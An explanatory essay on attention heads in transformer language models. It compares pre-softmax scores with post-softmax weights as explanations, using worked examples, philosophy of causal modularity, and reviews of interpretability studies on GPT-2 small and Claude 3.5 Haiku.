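# Attention scores before softmax and attention weights after it as explanations of what a head does

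## How an attention head turns scores into weights

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads move information between them. For each token, a head computes a number for that token and for every token before it. These numbers determine how much information the head takes from each token, and a head "attends" to a token when it gives it a large number. Why a given head attends to the tokens it does is a standard question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow.

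An attention head first computes a score for each pair of tokens. It then passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. A researcher explaining why a head attended to a token could cite either the score or the weight. The score depends only on that pair of tokens, but the weight depends on every token the head could have attended to, so it can change when nothing about the pair has changed.

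### One head, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each. It uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

Each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They think of it as a channel that carries information between all the layers but does no processing itself. Here xᵢ denotes the residual-stream vector at position i. In the toy models they trained, xᵢ typically had 768 entries, enough for 12 heads working with 64 entries each.

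A head multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices (after a normalization step that most analyses fold into the matrices):

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The attending token, at query position i, supplies the query qᵢ. Each token it may attend to, at key position j, supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. In the example, the last "to" supplies the query, and "Mary", "John", "store" and the rest each supply a key and a value.

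The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A dot product is large when two vectors point the same way, so the score measures how well the key matches the query. Dot products tend to be larger for vectors with more entries, so the head divides them by the square root of the number of entries, which is 8 for vectors with 64 entries.

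Next comes the causal mask. A language model learns to predict the next token, so it must not have access to tokens further on. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which leaves only keys with j ≤ i. Softmax then exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each result by their total:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(sᵢₘ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight, and the sum under the line is the softmax denominator. As an invented example, suppose the token "to" can attend to only three keys: "Mary" with a score of 3, "John" with 1 and "store" with 0. The exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the weights are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Every available key gets a positive weight, even if its score is negative, because exponentials are always positive. A head's attention pattern is the full set of its weights on one input.

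Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix, W_O, to bring it back to the size of the residual stream:

hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The layer sums the outputs of its heads and adds the total to xᵢ. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the same steps for the decoder-only models that now dominate. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the late layers that, at the final "to", put an average weight of 0.59 on the name that should come next and then copy that name towards the output.

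### The query-key and output-value circuits

Elhage and colleagues regrouped these steps in a way that most later work has followed. They studied toy attention-only transformers with at most two layers. The query and key affect the head's output only through their dot product, so the two matrices that produce them can merge into one, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, called the query-key (QK) circuit. The score is then xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, divided by √d. The value and output matrices merge in the same way into W_OV = W_O W_V, the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what a token contributes once the head attends to it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that others had noted much of this algebra before, but they introduced the names and the practice of studying the two circuits separately.

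In a one-layer model, the residual stream holds only the tokens themselves, so each circuit becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The QK table gives the score between any query token and any key token. The OV table gives the effect of an attended token on the prediction of the next one. Elhage and colleagues could read patterns from these tables, such as "Israel" followed later by "K" and then "nes", which together begin "Knesset".

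"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also describes a bug that shows how separate the QK and OV circuits are. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word attended to "keep".

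The QK circuit produces scores, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights multiply what the OV circuit produces. The score is linear in each of its two vectors, and for fixed weights the head's output is linear in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues use this linearity in a thought experiment where they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In their attention-only models, the final predictions of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

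Freezing the attention patterns takes the softmax step as given, but that step is at issue here. Elhage and colleagues describe the attention pattern as a function of the query and key tokens, then add in a footnote that it is technically a function of all the tokens up to the query position, because softmax normalizes over all of them. Elsewhere they warn that entries in the QK table are not comparable between different queries, and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them.

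An attention score depends on only one pair of residual-stream vectors. Beyond the first layer, those vectors already contain information from other tokens, so the score can depend on many more than two tokens. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It can do so only because a head in an earlier layer has copied into each position some information about the token before it. The key at position j then partly describes the token at position j − 1.

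### Features, circuits and interventions

People can't interpret a 768-entry vector by reading its numbers, so researchers look for features in it. Ferrando and colleagues note that "feature" has no agreed definition but usually means a property of the input that people can interpret, such as "this is a name" or "this text is in French". Much current work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. To find such directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns a long list of directions, often many thousands. It rebuilds each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few of them, and the result is close to the original but rarely identical. Because a score is linear in each of its two vectors, writing both vectors as such sums also splits the score into contributions from pairs of features.

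Wang and colleagues use the word "circuit" in a second, wider sense, to mean a part of the model's whole computation that is responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small and accounts for most of the model's ability to pick "Mary" over "John" in sentences where "John" occurs twice. The model picks correctly in 99.3% of such sentences. Some of the heads detect the repeated "John". Others use this to alter the query of the heads that copy names, so that those heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The weight on "Mary" therefore depends partly on what happens to the weights on "John", which makes this a concrete case of the question about scores and weights.

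Researchers test claims of this kind with interventions, in which they change an activation inside the model and see how the output changes. They can replace the activation with zero, noise, an average over many inputs, or the value the same component had on a different input. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave results that were too noisy, so they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. When they disabled the main name-copying heads, other heads that had done little before began copying the names instead. An intervention on one part can thus change what other parts do, which makes it harder to infer the first part's role from the result.

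### Invariance and modularity

Philosophers of science face the related problem of what makes a description of a system an explanation and not just a correct summary of its behaviour. James Woodward gives an influential answer in *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002). In his account, a mechanism consists of parts whose behaviour follows generalizations that are invariant under interventions, and it must be possible in principle to change one part independently of the others.

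An intervention on X, in this sense, is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on a storm, so low readings and storms are correlated. If someone sets the barometer's dial with a random number generator, the correlation disappears. The relation between dial and storm is not invariant under interventions on the dial, so it is not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the conditions an intervention must meet, including that it takes complete control of X, does not affect Y by any other route, and leaves Y's other causes at the values they had. These conditions are often hard to meet in a real experiment. They are much easier to meet inside a neural network, because a researcher can overwrite one activation and hold any others fixed.

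Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, under which a spring's force is proportional to its extension, fails when the spring is stretched too far, while Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) connects invariance with explanatory depth. On Woodward's view, an explanation is deeper the more it reveals about how the outcome would have changed if things had been different.

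Modularity is about the relation between parts. Woodward's example is a block sliding down a slope under gravity and friction. Greasing the slope changes the rule for friction but not the rule for gravity. Moving the apparatus somewhere with weaker gravity changes the rule for gravity. It also reduces friction, because the block presses less hard on the slope, but the rule linking friction to that pressure stays the same. Modularity requires only that a part's rule stay the same when another part changes, so its value can change. Similarly, the heads that took over in GPT-2 small changed their outputs but not their matrices. If changing the rule for one supposed part automatically changes the rule for another, Woodward concludes that the division into parts was wrong.

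Two descriptions of an attention head could agree on every output and still disagree about what depends on what, so matching the outputs is not enough to settle which is right. The same problem arises with linear equations. Suppose Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V are outside influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The new equation for Z fits every observation as well as the original. But the original pair implies that changing Y by hand will change Z, while the rewritten pair implies that it won't.

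Cartwright, in *Modularity*, argues against Woodward, Judea Pearl and others that causality doesn't require modularity. If that's right, a quantity inside a network could be a real cause and still fail the modularity test. Woodward's condition is also hard to meet in practice. He doubts that many of the box-and-arrow diagrams in psychology satisfy it, since the psychologists who draw them seldom show that the boxes can be changed separately. Still, the condition suits interpretability research fairly well, because researchers there already change one component at a time and predict how the rest will behave.

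The condition requires a unit of explanation to stay the same when something else changes. In an attention head, the obvious thing to change is another token. We can test a statement about one query and one key by keeping both fixed, changing a different key, and checking whether the statement still holds.

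## What softmax keeps and discards from the scores

Four facts about softmax determine how much a score or a weight can explain, and each takes only a line or two of algebra. They hold for one query at a time, so the query's index can go: sⱼ is the score of key j for that query, aⱼ is its weight, and

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

With one more token added to the earlier invented example, the final "to" has scores of 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John", and 0 each for "store" and "drink". The exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72, 1 and 1. They sum to 24.80, so the weights are about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04.

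### Adding a constant to every score

Suppose every score for this query goes up by the same constant c. Each exponential then grows by the factor exp(c). So does their sum, and the factor cancels:

exp(sⱼ + c) / Σₘ exp(sₘ + c) = exp(c) exp(sⱼ) / (exp(c) Σₘ exp(sₘ)) = aⱼ

Softmax is shift invariant, so scores of 103, 101, 100 and 100 give the same weights as 3, 1, 0 and 0. Software makes use of this property. Exponentials of large numbers overflow, so most serious implementations first subtract the largest score from every score, as Morrow (2026) points out in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. No exponential is then larger than 1.

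A raw score therefore can't be interpreted without the other scores. "Mary" has a weight of 0.81 with a score of 3, but if the three other keys each scored 10, the same 3 would give it a weight of about 0.0003. A key with a score of 0 gets nearly all the weight if the others score −10, so a score of 0 doesn't mean "no match" in softmax, even though the dot product of two unrelated vectors is close to 0.

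The constant can differ from one query to the next, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues warn that entries in the QK table are not comparable between queries.

Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the weights. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves both results. Doubling the scores in the example to 6, 2, 0 and 0 raises the weight on "Mary" from 0.81 to 0.98. As the multiplier grows, the top key's weight approaches 1, and in the limit only the order of the scores matters.

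### The ratio of two weights

Dividing one weight by another removes the denominator, because both weights have the same one:

aⱼ / aₖ = exp(sⱼ) / exp(sₖ) = exp(sⱼ − sₖ)

log(aⱼ / aₖ) = sⱼ − sₖ

The ratio between two keys' attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so other keys don't affect it. If the score for "Mary" is 2 higher than the score for "John", the weight on "Mary" is e² ≈ 7.39 times the weight on "John".

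If we add a fifth key, "Anna", with a score of 4, its exponential of 54.60 brings the sum to 79.40. "Anna" gets a weight of 0.688, "Mary" 0.253, "John" 0.034, and "store" and "drink" 0.013 each. "Mary" has lost more than two thirds of its weight, although its key, the query and its score are unchanged. The ratio of the "Mary" weight to the "John" weight is still 7.39, because all four old weights are multiplied by the same factor, 0.312, which is the share of the total weight that "Anna" doesn't take.

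The log-ratio identity also shows exactly how much softmax discards. Given all the weights for a query, we can take the logarithms of their ratios to recover every score difference, and therefore every score up to a single unknown constant added to all of them. For a query with 1,000 keys, softmax keeps 999 independent score differences and discards only that constant.

The whole attention pattern keeps nearly all the information in the scores, but a single weight leaves most of it out. A weight of 0.81 on "Mary" could come from one other token whose score is 1.45 lower, or from a thousand other tokens whose scores are each 8.36 lower.

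### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed this kind of fixed ratio as an axiom about choice. Under his axiom, the relative odds of picking one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. A diner who picks soup twice as often as salad should still do so when the menu also includes fish. This property is usually called independence from irrelevant alternatives.

If Luce's choice axiom holds and no option has a probability of zero, each option has a positive value v, and the probability of choosing it is its value divided by the sum of all the options' values. We can find these values by giving any one option, the reference, a value of 1 and giving each other option a value equal to its odds of being chosen over the reference. Softmax is this rule with v = exp(s), where s is the option's score. Choosing a different reference multiplies all the values by the same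 factor, which is the same as adding a constant to all the scores, so the arbitrary offset of the scores corresponds to the arbitrary unit of Luce's values.

The rule also lets a choice be split into stages. The probability of picking an item from a large set equals the probability that the pick falls in a smaller set containing it, times the probability of picking the item from that smaller set. In the example, the four old keys together keep 0.312 of the weight after "Anna" is added. "Mary" still has 0.810 of their combined weight, so its new weight is 0.312 × 0.810 = 0.253.

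The axiom has a well-known counterexample when applied to people's choices. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. The axiom keeps the odds of car against red bus even, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets a probability of one third. But the blue bus gives the commuter no new reason to leave the car at home, so the car's probability should stay at one half.

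In an attention head, the ratio between two weights follows from the softmax formula rather than being a hypothesis. Repeated tokens therefore affect the weights in the same way that duplicate buses affect choice probabilities under the axiom. If a second "Mary" with a score of 3 replaces "Anna" as the fifth key, the weight on the first "Mary" drops from 0.81 to 0.45, the two together get 0.89, and "John" falls from 0.11 to 0.06. Each "Mary" still has 7.39 times the weight of "John", but the pair has 14.8 times as much. An explanation that treats both occurrences as one item has to account for how many there are, even though the head computes the same score for each.

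### The log of the denominator

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula separates a weight into two parts:

log aⱼ = sⱼ − L,  where L = log Σₘ exp(sₘ)

The weight on key j is exp(sⱼ − L), where L is the log of the softmax denominator. In the four-key example, L is 3.21, so the weight on "Mary" is exp(3 − 3.21) = 0.81. With "Anna" present, L is 4.37, and the weight on "Mary" is exp(3 − 4.37) = 0.25. The score of "Mary" is 3 in both cases, so the change in its weight comes only from L.

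L, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, is at least as large as the largest score, because the sum includes that score's exponential. It exceeds the largest score by at most the logarithm of the number of keys. O'Desky (2026) describes L as a smoothed maximum in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*. The logarithm of a key's weight is its score minus L, so it measures roughly how far the key's score falls below the largest score.

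*Don't Read Everything* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to separate matching from competition. Subtracting L, which is the same for every key, leaves the keys' ranking unchanged but makes them compete for a fixed total. The paper studies linear attention, a kind of attention that takes less computation and keeps the dot products but drops the denominator. The contributions of all past tokens then add up, and one useful token can get lost among many others.

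To restore some of the competition, they adjusted the query using the curvature of L, which they estimated from how the past keys vary. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.88 to 16.92 on the WikiText benchmark. The result is only indirect evidence that the competition is useful, because the adjustment is a rough substitute for L.

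L is not purely a fact about the rivals, since the sum includes the key's own exponential. Comparing a key with all the others together removes the overlap:

log(aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ)) = sⱼ − log Σₘ≠ⱼ exp(sₘ)

The left side is the log odds of key j against all the other keys. For "Mary" it is 3 − 1.55 = 1.45 with four keys, or odds of about 4.3 to 1. With "Anna" present it is 3 − 4.08 = −1.08, or odds of about 1 to 3. The pair's own score and the contribution of the other keys are separate terms, so raising the score of "Mary" by 1 raises its log odds by 1, whatever the other keys are.

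### How a weight responds to a change in one score

On the scale of the weights themselves, the effect of a score does depend on the other keys. The derivative of L with respect to one score sₖ is exp(sₖ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ), which is the weight aₖ. Differentiating log aⱼ = sⱼ − L and multiplying by aⱼ then gives

∂aⱼ/∂sₖ = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) if k = j

∂aⱼ/∂sₖ = −aⱼaₖ if k ≠ j

The weights are the first derivatives of L, and O'Desky obtains these expressions as its second derivatives. The effects are therefore symmetric, so a small rise in the score of "John" lowers the weight on "Mary" by as much as an equal rise in the score of "Mary" would lower the weight on "John".

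With four keys, the weight on "Mary" rises at a rate of 0.154 per unit of its own score. It falls at a rate of 0.089 per unit of the score of "John" and 0.033 per unit of each of the other two scores. The four rates sum to zero because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged (shift invariance).

After "Anna" is added, the weight on "Mary" rises by 0.189 per unit of its own score and falls by 0.174 per unit of the score of "Anna". The rate for "John" shrinks from 0.089 to 0.009, so a small change in the score of "John" has about a tenth of its former effect on the weight on "Mary", although neither token has changed.

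Derivatives describe only small changes, and the gap can be bigger for larger ones. Raising the score of "Mary" from 3 to 4 adds 0.11 to its weight when there are four keys, but 0.23 when "Anna" is present as a fifth. A weight responds most to its own score when the weight is 0.5, and barely responds when it is near 0 or 1. So a feature that adds 1 to a score could be decisive in one sentence and make almost no difference in another.

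The minus sign in the second formula means that raising one key's score always lowers every other key's weight. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) apply this to tracing what caused a head to attend to a token. Something that raises the token's score matters only to the extent that it raises that score more than the scores of other tokens. If it raises all the scores equally, the head's weights stay the same.

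### Terms that depend only on the query

Any part of the score that is the same for every key acts as a constant, so softmax removes it. The commonest case comes from bias vectors, which are learned constants that many models add to their queries and keys:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ + b_Q  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ + b_K

Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

qᵢ · kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) + b_Q · (W_K xⱼ) + (W_Q xᵢ) · b_K + b_Q · b_K

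The last two terms contain the key bias b_K but not xⱼ. They add the same amount to the score of every key, so they cancel in the softmax, and the key bias has no effect on the head. The query bias remains in the second term, where it raises the scores of some keys over others regardless of the query token.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved this and tested it on RoBERTa and BART language models. They replaced every key bias with zeros, ones, tens, or random numbers between −5 and 5, and fed the models 100 sentences from the Wikipedia article on machine learning. No entry in the models' final vectors changed by more than 0.0001. When they replaced the query biases with random numbers from the same range, some entries in the smaller RoBERTa model changed by more than 10.

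The larger RoBERTa model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 96.44% accuracy both before and after its key biases were randomized. Randomizing the query biases instead lowered accuracy to 70.07%. GPT-2 small had an average test loss of 2.9251 when trained from scratch with key biases and 2.9250 when trained without them.

The tiny changes came from rounding. In exact arithmetic, the scores 0.1 and 0.2 give the same weights as 5.1 and 5.2, but when Namazifar and colleagues computed both on a computer, the results agreed only to about nine decimal places. Such errors accumulate over many layers.

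These experiments are a problem for anyone explaining a head by its raw scores, because two copies of a model can have very different scores in every head and still produce the same text. An explanation of why "Mary" scored 3 in one copy would be wrong about the other, where "Mary" might score 13, even though both copies attend to "Mary" equally.

Terms that vary from key to key do not cancel in softmax, even if they are the same for every query. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds such a term, a learned number for each key. Adding b to a key's score multiplies its exponential by exp(b), so a positive b raises that token's weight relative to the others and a negative b lowers it. Adding 1 to the score of "John" in the example would lower the ratio of the weight on "Mary" to the weight on "John" from 7.39 to 2.72.

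Softmax cancels only part of some other terms. ALiBi, a method for making attention depend on distance, subtracts μ(i − j) from the score between a query at position i and a key at position j, where μ is a fixed positive number for each head. The score for a token ten places back falls by 10μ. The added term, −μ(i − j), equals −μi + μj. Softmax cancels −μi because it is the same for every key, so ALiBi has the same effect on the weights as adding μj, which is larger for later keys.

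In O'Desky's general form, a score that is linear in the query vector and in the key vector, apart from added constants, splits in only one way into four parts: one that depends on both vectors, one on the key alone, one on the query alone, and a constant. Softmax removes the query-only part and the constant if they are the same at every key position, but keeps either one if it varies with the distance between query and key. The constant in ALiBi varies with distance, and so does the query-only part in many models that use rotary position encoding.

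### Key biases under rotary position encoding

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, is now a common way of representing word order. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates every point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations matters:

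sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · R(j − i) kⱼ / √d

Here R(j − i) is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. The standard implementation adds the bias before rotating, so the rotation applies to the bias as well. *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) writes the operations in this order. The key bias then contributes qᵢ · R(j − i) b_K / √d to the score. This contribution depends on the key's position j, so it need not cancel in the softmax.

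Suppose a head has a single pair of entries that turns by 30 degrees per position. Suppose also that the query and the key bias point the same way, and that the bias would add 2 to each score without rotation. With rotation, it adds 2 times the cosine of the angle, which is 2 at the query's own position, 1 two tokens back, and 0 three tokens back. If a key at the query's position and a key three tokens back match the query equally well apart from the bias, the nearer one gets 7.39 times the weight of the other. Without rotation, they would get equal weights.

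The bias can still cancel in special cases, such as when it is zero or when two positions give the same cosine. Some models rotate only part of each vector. O'Desky lists one example, Pythia-70m, which rotates the first quarter of each head's entries. In these models, any key bias on the unrotated entries cancels as before.

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, found the effect in a trained model. Their models match captions such as "X is on the left of Y" to one-dimensional images ten pixels long. To tell left from right, a head must consistently give a higher score to the object on one side, whatever the objects are. With ordinary position vectors, the key bias drops out of the difference between the two objects' scores, but with rotary encoding, a term containing the bias and the difference between the two rotations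 remains.

When Yamamoto and colleagues computed this term in the trained model, it varied clearly with the distance between the objects. When they set it to zero in their calculation, the heads still mostly favoured a consistent side, because the key matrix maps the different objects to nearly the same direction, so the rotation acts on them all alike. The key bias is therefore only part of the reason such a model prefers one side.

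### Which quantities are modular with respect to other keys

Adding "Anna" tested modularity in Woodward's sense, because the query and the other keys stayed fixed. A second test adds 10 to every score to show which quantities depend on the scores' arbitrary offset.

| Quantity | Four keys | With "Anna" added | With 10 added to all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "Mary" | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Score of "Mary" minus score of "John" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
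| Weight on "Mary" | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Log denominator | 3.21 | 4.37 | 13.21 |

The raw score depends on only one query and one key, so other keys don't affect it. But its offset is arbitrary, so its size can't be used to explain the head's behaviour without another score for comparison. The difference between two scores has no arbitrary offset and isn't affected by keys outside the pair. It can be used to explain why a head attends to "Mary" more than to "John", but not why it attends to "Mary" at all. The relative score also has no arbitrary offset, but it changes whenever any other key's score does.

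The weight on "Mary" is not modular, because it depends on all the keys. Weights do follow an invariant rule, since the softmax formula never changes, but that rule applies to the whole set of keys rather than to one query-key pair. A change in the scores also can't alter only one weight, because the weights must sum to 1. A researcher can overwrite a single weight after softmax, but the weights then no longer sum to 1, which never happens in the output of softmax itself.

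Even a key that matches badly adds to the denominator and so lowers the other weights. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that this makes the weights vary with absolute position in models with rotary encoding, even though the rotation makes scores depend on the distance between tokens and not on where they are in the text. Later queries can attend to more keys, so their denominators contain more terms.

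These results apply when a key changes inside the head and the query stays fixed. Adding the word "Anna" to the prompt could also change the query, because earlier layers could carry information about "Anna" into the vector at the final "to". The scores of both "Mary" and "John" would then change, and the difference between them could change too. In GPT-2 small, for example, earlier heads alter the query of the name-copying heads.

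## Explaining a head's scores key by key

Other keys can't change a key's score directly, so researchers can explain each score separately. They usually do this by splitting the score into an exact sum of smaller parts that a person can interpret.

### Multiplying out the features

A sparse autoencoder's sum of features becomes exact with two additions: a bias vector that is the same for every token, and an error, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. For the query position i and the key position j:

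xᵢ = Σₘ fₘ wₘ + b + eᵢ

xⱼ = Σₙ gₙ wₙ + b + eⱼ

Here wₘ is the direction of feature m, fₘ is how strongly that feature is active at the query position, and gₙ is how strongly feature n is active at the key position. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (wₘᵀ W_QK wₙ) / √d + (terms that contain a bias or an error)

Each feature pair contributes the product of the two features' activations and an interaction strength that depends only on the head's weights. If 30 features are active at each position, the query and key sides each have 32 parts, including a bias and an error, so the score has 1,024 terms.

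In the invented example with "Mary" and "John", suppose the vector at the final "to" has two active features, "a name comes next" with an activation of 2 and "John has occurred twice" with an activation of 1. The vector at "John" has the features "is a name" with an activation of 1.5 and "is John" with an activation of 2. Assume there is no bias or error. The last number in each product below is the interaction strength, already divided by √d.

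| Query feature | "is a name" (1.5) | "is John" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 3.3 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "John has occurred twice" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × (−1.2) = −2.4 |

The four terms add up to 1, which is the score of "John". The vector at "Mary" also has "is a name" with 1.5 but lacks "is John", so only the left column applies and the score is 3.

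The largest term, 3.3, is the same for both names. It helps explain why the head attends to names more than to "store", but not why it attends to "Mary" more than to "John". The difference of 2 between the two names' scores comes entirely from the right column. A researcher who sorted the terms of the "Mary" score by size would put 3.3 first and wouldn't find the reason for the preference in the list, which is a negative term in the "John" score.

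The terms also add up to the right score for any choice of directions, even random ones, because the error term includes whatever the directions miss. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the model uses those features. Researchers need interventions to show that it does.

### Feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this expansion, which they call QK attribution, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, where they work. Their group's earlier graphs showed how features influence one another on a single prompt but took the attention patterns as given. This made the graphs useless on many prompts, where the main question was why a head had attended to one token and not another.

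The new method uses a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at each layer. It computes how much each head contributes to each link between features at two positions. It then lists the feature pairs behind the scores of the most important heads, in order of size.

One prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The older graph showed only that the model had copied "Sally" from its first occurrence. The QK attributions showed that the first "Sally" scored higher because the heads favour names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

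To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads that contributed most to the copying, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally". They did this only inside the QK circuits of those heads, so the information the heads copied stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

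In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the score of "Sue" came from two separate interactions, one between a "Mary" feature in the query and a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and the other between "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. So the head was adding the results of at least two matching rules, which no single pair of query and key directions could reproduce.

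Another prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The heads that carry this answer pair a "correct answer" feature in the key with both the query's bias and a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The bias makes the heads favour correct answers somewhat in any context.

Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of answer B, and in further runs also raised it on the tokens of A or C. The model's answer changed accordingly. This was their closest test of competition between keys, because it moves the scores of rival keys in opposite directions. They could not determine how the model identifies the correct answer, because autoencoder errors hid the relevant inputs.

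Kamath and colleagues also studied yes-or-no questions. When asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model outputs "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it outputs "No". The researchers found that some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, while discordance heads attend when they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and pairing "red" with "banana" does the reverse. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of that.

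They then ran the yellow prompt, but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Flipping "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change. The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, where a query feature for numbers that are 5 apart interacts with the "5" or the "6".

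These are good tests of the feature pairs, because changing a feature that supposedly raised a score changed the attention weight and then the answer. But each test used the competing keys from only one prompt, and keys with higher scores could have hidden the effect.

### What the list of pairs leaves out

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not directly explain the attention pattern itself", because the pattern depends on how the scores at many positions compare. Explaining why a head attended to one token may require knowing why it did not attend to the others. The method gives the terms for every position, including negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the negative terms that matter and had to look for them by hand.

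In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool for examining heads, with QK attributions included. They still studied only one query and one key at a time, and they write that they would not detect any rule that relies on competition among keys.

Luger and colleagues also found that the terms that make up one score may not reveal the head's general rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second to the first. On individual examples, the QK attributions pair a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which would seem to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

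They also re-examined the head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Its key side responds to various features that mark some content as relevant, for instance in sentiment classification or in a dialogue between two speakers. The autoencoder lists these features separately, and they point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so for this head they are almost one feature.

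### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

A score can also be split along directions that come from the head itself. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, writes any matrix as a sum of paired directions, each pair with its own strength:

W_QK = Σₙ σₙ pₙ rₙᵀ

sᵢⱼ = Σₙ (xᵢ · pₙ) σₙ (rₙ · xⱼ) / √d

The directions pₙ and rₙ are called singular vectors, and the strengths σₙ singular values. The pₙ are at right angles to one another, and so are the rₙ. Each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction, so there are no cross terms. The sum is exact and requires no autoencoder, and for a head in GPT-2 small it has at most 64 terms.

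In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated why these directions are often meaningful, even though there is no obvious reason they should be. They trained a toy model with 20 features in a 10-dimensional space, together with a head that had to attend whenever the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

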